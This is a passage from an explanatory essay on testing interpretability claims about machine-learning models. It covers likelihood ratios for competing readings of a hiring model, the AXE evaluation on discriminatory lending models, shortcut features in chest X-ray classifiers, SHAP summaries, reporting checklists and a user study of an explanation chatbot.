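One objection to these standards is that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. In the Breakout experiment, the error could be in the reading, the saliency method, or the assumption that an agent that recognises tunnels will produce the same saliency map for all of them. This is a good reason to measure the model's output directly and to use more than one kind of substitution, but it doesn't justify keeping a reading after all its predictions have failed.

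A successful prediction isn't proof either. Merry and colleagues point out that experiments can show a claim is consistent with a model's observed behaviour, but not that it must hold for every input. A proof is sometimes possible when the relevant part of the model is simple, but rarely in large networks. Their example is a component that computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ above zero. Its slope is 2β₁(age − 50), which is zero only at 50, so the formula alone shows that the risk is lowest at that age, without any need to test the model.

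The standards may also be too demanding. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three criteria, and none meets all of them. Attention maps, which show how strongly a language model connects each word to the others, meet none. The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement, but some evidence supports them. Changing a single internal feature often affects several behaviours, or works for some inputs and not for others. One feature linked to refusing requests, found using chat conversations, didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

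The best response to this objection is to narrow the claim. "This feature controls refusals in chat conversations" can be true and useful to a company that runs a chatbot, even if the feature does something else on web pages. A claim has to make correct predictions for the inputs it covers, and whoever makes it should specify those inputs.

### Seven changes in ten trials

A reading often predicts a tendency instead of a fixed result, so a single output can't rule it out. In this invented example, a hiring model scores CVs out of 100, and its explanations highlight the applicant's first name. Reading A is that the model uses the gender the name suggests. Reading B is that it uses the name only to work out which sentences are about the applicant.

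An auditor takes ten women's CVs and replaces each first name with a man's. She counts a score as changed if it moves by at least two points. She estimates that 80% of the scores will change if reading A is right, and that 20% will change even if reading B is right, because almost any edit will move some scores. She decides in advance that seven or more changes will count against B, three or fewer will count against A, and anything in between will leave the question open.

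The score changes for seven of the ten CVs. To compare the readings, she divides the probability of this result under A by its probability under B, which gives the likelihood ratio:

(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.2⁷ × 0.8³) = 4⁷ / 4³ = 4⁴ = 256

Each change multiplies the ratio by 4, and each CV without a change divides it by 4. If the auditor initially thought the readings equally likely, the odds are now 256 to 1 in favour of A. If she initially thought B was 20 times as likely as A, the odds are now about 13 to 1 in favour of A.

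The ratio depends heavily on the percentages she chose. If A had predicted changes in 60% of CVs and B in 40%, the same seven changes would have given a ratio of only 1.5⁴, or about 5. It therefore helps to test substitutions for which the readings give very different predictions.

The calculation also assumes that the ten trials are independent. Suppose the seven CVs whose scores changed all follow one template, the other three follow another, and the model always treats CVs with the same template alike. The auditor then has only two independent trials, one with a change and one without. The ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the result favors neither reading.

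Dependence is usually less extreme. A rough correction divides the exponent by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of trials and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten trials, the ratio falls from 256 to about 19 if the correlation is 0.1, and to about 3 if it is 0.5.

The auditor may also have left out a reading. Suppose the men's names she chose were more common than the women's names they replaced. Reading C, that the model favours common names of either gender, predicts a change in 70% of CVs.

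| Reading | Probability of exactly seven changes | Predicted changes if a common woman's name replaces a rare one |
|---|---|---|
| A: gender | 20% | 20% |
| B: identifying the applicant | 0.08% | 20% |
| C: common names | 27% | 70% |

Reading C fits the result slightly better than A does. The ratio of 256 is still correct, but it only compares A with B, so it can't support an accusation of sex discrimination while C remains possible. The auditor should next replace rare women's names with common ones, because A and C predict very different results from this change.

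### Choosing between explanations of a discriminatory model

The tests so far compare readings of one explanation. An auditor may also have several explanations of one prediction and want to know which is correct. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a method called AXE that scores explanations without running the model on any artificial inputs. It has four steps:

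1. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar records in the data.
3. Predict the model's output from its outputs for those records.
4. Repeat this for every record, and calculate the share of predictions that are correct.

Suppose a lending model accepts men and refuses women. If sex is the most important feature in an explanation, the most similar records all belong to people of the same sex, so they received the same decision and the prediction is correct. If the most important feature is instead the length of the loan, the most similar records include both men and women, and the prediction is often wrong.

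Other evaluations change the features and measure how the output changes, but it is hard to know how large the change to the features should be. Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns 1 when x₁ is above zero and ignores x₂. The data form four clusters, centred on 2 or −2 for each feature. For a record at (2, 2), a small change to x₁ has no effect, which makes x₁ look as irrelevant as x₂. A change large enough to flip the output will often land between the clusters, where there are few real records. AXE correctly rates x₁ above x₂ because records with similar values of x₁ have the same output.

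Some developers and researchers have built models that yield innocent-looking explanations. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten set-ups with such models, using data on lending and criminal justice. Every model based its decisions on sex or race. For each model, they wrote explanations that each named one feature as the most important, then checked whether AXE scored the explanation naming sex or race higher than those naming the innocent features.

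| Evaluation | What it measures | Set-ups in which the correct explanation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | How well the top feature predicts the model's output on real records | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | How much the output changes when the top feature changes | 7 of 10 |
| PGU | How little the output changes when an unimportant feature changes | 3 of 10 |

AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.96 and 1.00, and the innocent ones between 0.68 and 0.77. Rawal and colleagues say PGI and PGU failed because both make much the same kind of artificial changes to inputs as SHAP and LIME. This seems plausible, and any test that changes inputs in the same way as the explanation method may repeat the method's mistakes.

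Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report the same results again in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, so the two papers contain only one experiment. The later paper examines whether explanations can distinguish between models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. It concludes that AXE can detect when a model uses a protected attribute, such as sex or race.

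The experiment doesn't establish this, because every model in it used a protected attribute. It shows that AXE picks out the correct explanation of a discriminatory model, but not that AXE would correctly indicate when a model doesn't discriminate. The innocuous features were also poor predictors of the models' outputs, which made the correct explanation easier to identify than it would be with a feature closely linked to sex or race.

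AXE would fail if another feature overlapped completely with sex. Suppose that in a bank's records, all the women work part-time and all the men work full-time. One model refuses women and another refuses part-time workers. The two models make the same decision for every record. AXE uses only the records, the model's decisions and the explanation, so it gives "sex" and "part-time work" perfect scores for both models. Like conditional Shapley values, AXE reflects which features predict the model's decisions in the data, not which features the model uses.

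An auditor could distinguish between the two models by submitting an application from a man who works part-time. Rawal and colleagues exclude such inputs because they think an explanation should depend only on the model's behaviour on data like the real records. Lee and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and want an interpretation to hold for unfamiliar inputs too. The second view is more useful for this claim. Unlike the 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, a man who works part-time is a possible applicant. None has applied to this bank yet, but if one did, the two models would treat him differently.

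## Wording and reporting the conclusion

Even after tests have ruled out some readings, it is easy to write a conclusion that claims more than the tests established. "The method scored this region highly", "the network relies on this region" and "this region shows how the disease works" could all appear in a report on the same heatmap, but they need very different evidence.

### Five claims from one chest X-ray

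Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss an experiment in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The saliency maps highlighted some regions that had nothing to do with disease, including the laterality marker, a letter that shows which side of the body is which. To test whether the marker affected the output, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

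The table puts five claims about the marker in order of how much evidence they need beyond the map.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The method gave the marker in this image a high score | The method's definition, baseline and settings | The map is enough |
| Swapping the marker changes the output for this image | The swap, compared with swapping another patch | The swaps support it |
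| The network relies on markers across a stated population of X-rays | The same test on a representative sample, with the spread of results | Some support |
| The network encodes the marker as a sign of which hospital took the image | Substitutions that separate the possible meanings, and a change to the internal representation itself | No support |
| The marker has something to do with how the infection affects the body | Evidence about patients | False |

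Evidence from new hospitals, where the networks lost about half their performance, also bears on the third claim. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis, but this no longer held at the new hospitals. The maps highlighted the edges of the images as well as the markers, so the drop doesn't show how much the networks relied on the markers.

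The evidence supports only the first three claims, not the fourth. A network could respond to the marker's typeface, brightness or position without representing hospitals. Finding information about hospitals in its internal activity wouldn't be enough either, as we saw with the sentiment neuron. The analyst would also have to alter that activity and check whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

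Researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their explanations support. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement found in published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong additional assumptions.

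The second statement treats a score as the result of a test that nobody has run, and the score can be very different from what that test would show. For 1 − e^(−5x), one of Sarpong and Commey's own functions, Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 0.993 with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Raising x by one more unit adds only 0.007 to the output, because the function has almost levelled off.

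Their objection to the first statement seems too strict when someone has changed the input. The swaps support the claim that one marker raised the network's output compared with another. This is a causal claim about the network and implies nothing about what causes the infection.

### When an average stands in for a population

Claims about what a model does across a population are usually based on a bar chart of each feature's average score. SHAP software ranks features by their mean absolute score over the training records. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared this ranking with three others, using one model that predicted income from census data and another that predicted the risk of death from a health survey.

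| Summary of a feature's scores | What a high rank means | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score | The scores are large on average | Capital gains ranked third for income |
| Range | The scores differ greatly between at least two records | Capital losses ranked second, up from eighth by the mean |
| Typical range (5th to 95th percentile) | The scores vary widely even without the extremes | White blood cell count still ranked highly, but red blood cell count didn't |
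| Share of records in which the feature is in the top three | The feature is often among the leading ones | Capital gains were in the top three for 20% of people, and weekly hours for 34% |

Someone who saw only the first ranking might report that capital gains are one of the model's three most important features. That is true on average, but for four people in five, capital gains are not among the top three. Weekly hours were a leading feature for more people than capital gains were, even though their mean score was lower (0.43 against 0.73).

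Okeson and colleagues then interviewed seven developers who had used interpretability tools before. Each developer answered questions about what the model had learned after looking at the usual ranking, then answered them again after seeing all four rankings. The developers became less certain, and several began to doubt their first answers, which most had based on a few highly ranked features. One said the extra charts had widened their "confidence intervals" for each feature's importance. Another then found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values.

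Greater uncertainty is an improvement only if the developers had been too confident, and the study didn't measure their accuracy. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so being asked the same questions twice may have caused some of the uncertainty. Okeson and colleagues chose this order so that they could observe how people's views changed.

Three developers looked for features that ranked highly on several charts, and one became more confident about age as a result. Agreement across charts can show that a feature's rank doesn't depend on the choice of summary, but not that the scores are right, because all four rankings use the same SHAP scores.

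The first set of charts already included plots of every feature's full distribution, but people still gave simple answers. A report should therefore give the share of people affected next to the average. Reading one extra number is also faster than comparing four charts, and time was the developers' most common worry.

### From the model to the world

It is easy to reject the claim that a laterality marker has something to do with the disease. If the maps had highlighted an unfamiliar pattern in the lungs instead, a researcher might have reported it as a discovery. Oh and Jin argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation can't justify this by themselves. They describe a chain with two links, in which each item approximates the one to its left:

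phenomenon f ← model h ← explanation g

Reliability, meaning that the model's predictions match real outcomes, concerns the first link, and faithfulness concerns the second. A claim about how the disease works also requires the model to reach its answers in the way the disease produces its effects. Neither check uses information about whether it does, so making the model more reliable or the explanation more faithful can't establish the claim. Oh and Jin support this argument with three cases.

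In the first case, the model uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere, as the laterality marker did. Tests at new hospitals exposed the problem, but the maps had shown the marker in the same way as real signs of disease. To tell the marker from those signs, researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

In the second, the shortcut works everywhere that anyone can test. In DeGrave and colleagues' data, some aspect of how patients were positioned was related to the diagnosis in the same way in both datasets. If that were true in every available hospital, a model that used positioning and a model that used signs of disease would make identical predictions, much like the bank models that refused women and part-time workers. Adding hospitals wouldn't distinguish them, because none would have a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Someone would have to edit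 an image or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way, and either would require knowledge that doesn't come from the model.

In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no shortcuts, but it may still work differently from the phenomenon. For example, one program could add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Their answers always match, but a faithful explanation of the second would be a false description of the first. If a scientist believed that her model shared the phenomenon's mechanism and it did, she would be right only by luck, because her evidence would have been just as good if it didn't.

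One reply is to allow only models with the right causal structure. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model could describe the world, but point out that the developers built that structure in. The structure also wouldn't determine how the model computes each step.

The argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms, but weaker for claims about which inputs make a difference. If the inputs are drug doses and the model is right about the effect of every dose, it also correctly predicts what would happen if a doctor changed the dose. But confirming that the model is right about every dose would take experiments on patients, the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin say is necessary.

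Philosophers distinguish how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that produces a phenomenon, from how-possibly explanations, which describe one that could. Oh and Jin report that Sullivan, a philosopher, defends complex models as a source of how-possibly explanations, and that Zednik makes a similar case for explanation methods as tools for exploration. On this view, the unfamiliar lung pattern is a hypothesis, which researchers could test by looking for the pattern in patients scanned in the same position on the same machine. The gene rankings described earlier serve a similar purpose.

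Oh and Jin agree that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but they require a hypothesis to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems whose workings are known, or be testable. Without this requirement, the laterality marker would be as good a candidate as the lung pattern. Most useful hypotheses are testable and therefore meet it, so the two sides differ little in practice. A researcher can write that the pattern *may* be a sign of the infection and name a test that could show it is not.

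In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. They propose analyzing models technically without making false explanatory claims about real phenomena.

### What two checklists would expose

Two papers from 2026 offer checklists for reporting explanations. Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items and covers any study that uses feature attributions for individual predictions. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer five questions for research papers about any kind of explanation method. The table lists the items that help readers interpret a result.

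| What to report | Checklist | Reading it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The output that the scores add up to, such as a probability or log odds | Ten-item | A score of 0.20 means 20 percentage points |
| What counts as a feature, and how the software displays the scores | Ten-item | Two maps with the same colours show equally strong evidence |
| The baseline | Ten-item | A score of zero means the feature did no harm |
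| What the method substitutes for absent features | Ten-item | The model uses a feature that only correlates with one it uses |
| Sampling, random seeds and uncertainty | Ten-item | The top feature in one run is the main reason for the prediction |
| The result of a randomisation check | Ten-item | The map shows what the network learned |
| Known failure modes, such as correlated features | Ten-item | Two related features each matter little |
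| A test of faithfulness | Both | The output describes the model, when it may not |
| A precise definition of what the explanation is for | Five-question | A map for "husky" shows why the label wasn't "shih-tzu" |
| A claim that an experiment could refute | Five-question | Any reading too vague to test |
| An evaluation with the intended users | Five-question | Readings that the researchers never thought of |

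The first item alone can change a conclusion. If the bank's score of 0.20 were in log odds, it would multiply the odds of default by e^0.20, or about 1.22. A risk of 10% would then rise to about 12%, not 30%.

Even so, a report could satisfy all ten items without resolving the disagreement between the bank's two readers. It could state that the scores explain the probability of default, that the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, and that the Shapley values are exact. None of this shows whether the two problems count separately or only in combination. Sarpong and Commey's table of failure modes doesn't include interactions between features. The five-question list would lead the bank to state a claim that a test could refute, but it doesn't require the bank to list rival readings either.

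Sarpong and Commey also give a filled-in example for a credit-risk model with 14 features. They warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect. This helps readers who might otherwise dismiss both features. Less helpfully, they say there is no sampling error because the calculation is exact. It is exact for the 1,000 reference records used, but if those are a sample, another 1,000 could give different scores.

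The ten-item list also helps when two reports disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error. Readers should conclude that the methods really disagree only if all of these match.

Neither paper reports a test of whether its checklist helps readers draw better conclusions. Sarpong and Commey call theirs a proposal. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that earlier research has met each of their five criteria separately, but concede that there may be no single paper that meets all five.

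They also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The figures suggest that most papers would fail at least one of the items related to how people interpret an explanation.

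### Telling readers what an explanation can't answer

A complete report still depends on readers noticing which questions it leaves open. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time:

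- SHAP scores for six features
- a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest changes that would lead to a different outcome
- individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the applicant's score would change as one feature varied and the rest stayed the same.

People usually read the displayed information correctly. When a question went beyond it, they made assumptions about how the explanation worked and rarely said they couldn't tell.

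| Explanation | Unsupported inference | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | A negative score shows which way to change the feature | 4 |
| Counterfactual | The features to change are the most important ones | 7 |
| ICE curves | The steepest or most striking curve belongs to the most important feature | 9 |
| ICE curves | Other applicants would have the same curves | 9 |

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", by analogy with software that hides its inner workings until users need to know about them. A SHAP chart is fine for finding the largest contribution, but someone deciding which way to change a feature needs to know how the method calculates the scores.

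Showing participants all three explanations together did not reliably fix the problem. They tended to stick with a favourite and treat any apparent agreement as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told them why their earlier inference was wrong.

The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which follows four steps:

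1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the current explanation can provide it.
3. If not, say why not.
4. Show an explanation that can, and say why it is suitable.

They tested it online with 316 people, who each saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. For each type of explanation, one group received only a brief note on what the explanation shows, a second used a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and a third used the full Navigator. The second and third groups had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. Six of the questions had no answer in the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

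| Unanswerable questions that people recognised | Note only | Told why not | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For SHAP scores, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 80.4% with the full Navigator. People who used the Navigator therefore hadn't simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered that accuracy.

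Some of the improvement may come from extra practice, because the groups with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. Extra practice can't explain the gap between the two chatbots, whose users took almost the same time. The test came straight after the training and used similar kinds of question, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. It also covered only one lending scenario, and most participants were non-technical.

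People shown ICE curves were marked wrong if they named the factors with the "biggest impact" on the applicant's score, but this scoring is open to question. Someone who picks the steepest curve has identified the feature the score is most sensitive to, which is a reasonable meaning of "impact", though not the one SHAP measures. The wording of the question may therefore explain part of the mistake.

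The study is good evidence that people need to hear both why an explanation can't answer their question and where to find the answer. It tested a chatbot, but the same approach seems sensible for a written report. The bank could write, "These scores do not show whether clearing the missed payment would be enough, but the model's prediction for an applicant with high debts and no missed payment does." The Navigator relied on a list of each method's limits that the researchers had written in advance, so it could warn people about SHAP in general but not about unlisted competing interpretations of a particular model.

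### A report of one result

The hiring audit described earlier left two readings possible. The model might use the gender a name suggests, or it might favour common names. Suppose the auditor now runs the missing test by replacing rare women's names with common ones in ten more CVs. The gender reading predicts that two scores will change, the common-name reading predicts seven, and two change. Her report, with invented figures, might read as follows.

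> The model gave this applicant 61 points out of 100, compared with an average of 68 for the company's last 500 applicants. With those applicants as the baseline, interventional SHAP values for the 12 fields of her CV give her first name −4.2 points, the lowest value of any field. Across five runs with different samples of the baseline, the value for her name stayed between −3.9 and −4.5. In ten other women's CVs, which the auditor chose at random, replacing the first name with a man's raised the score by at least two points in seven cases. In another ten, replacing a rare woman's name with a common one changed the score by that much in two cases. The auditor set the threshold and each reading's predictions before running the tests, and no two CVs used the same template. Under those predictions, the results are 256 times as likely if the model infers gender from the name as if it uses names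 only to work out which sentences are about the applicant, and about 157 times as likely as if it favours common names. The auditor therefore rejects the last two readings. The model may infer gender, but it may instead have learned a separate association for each name, or it may respond to the age that a name suggests, because the men's names were more popular among younger people. Testing names that are rare in the training data but clearly male or female would help to separate the first two of these remaining readings, and pairs of names from the same generation would test the third. In this model, replacing a woman's first name with one of the men's names tested often raises the score, though with only ten CVs the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. These results do not show what the model encodes about gender, how a retrained model would behave, or whether men would do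 the job better.
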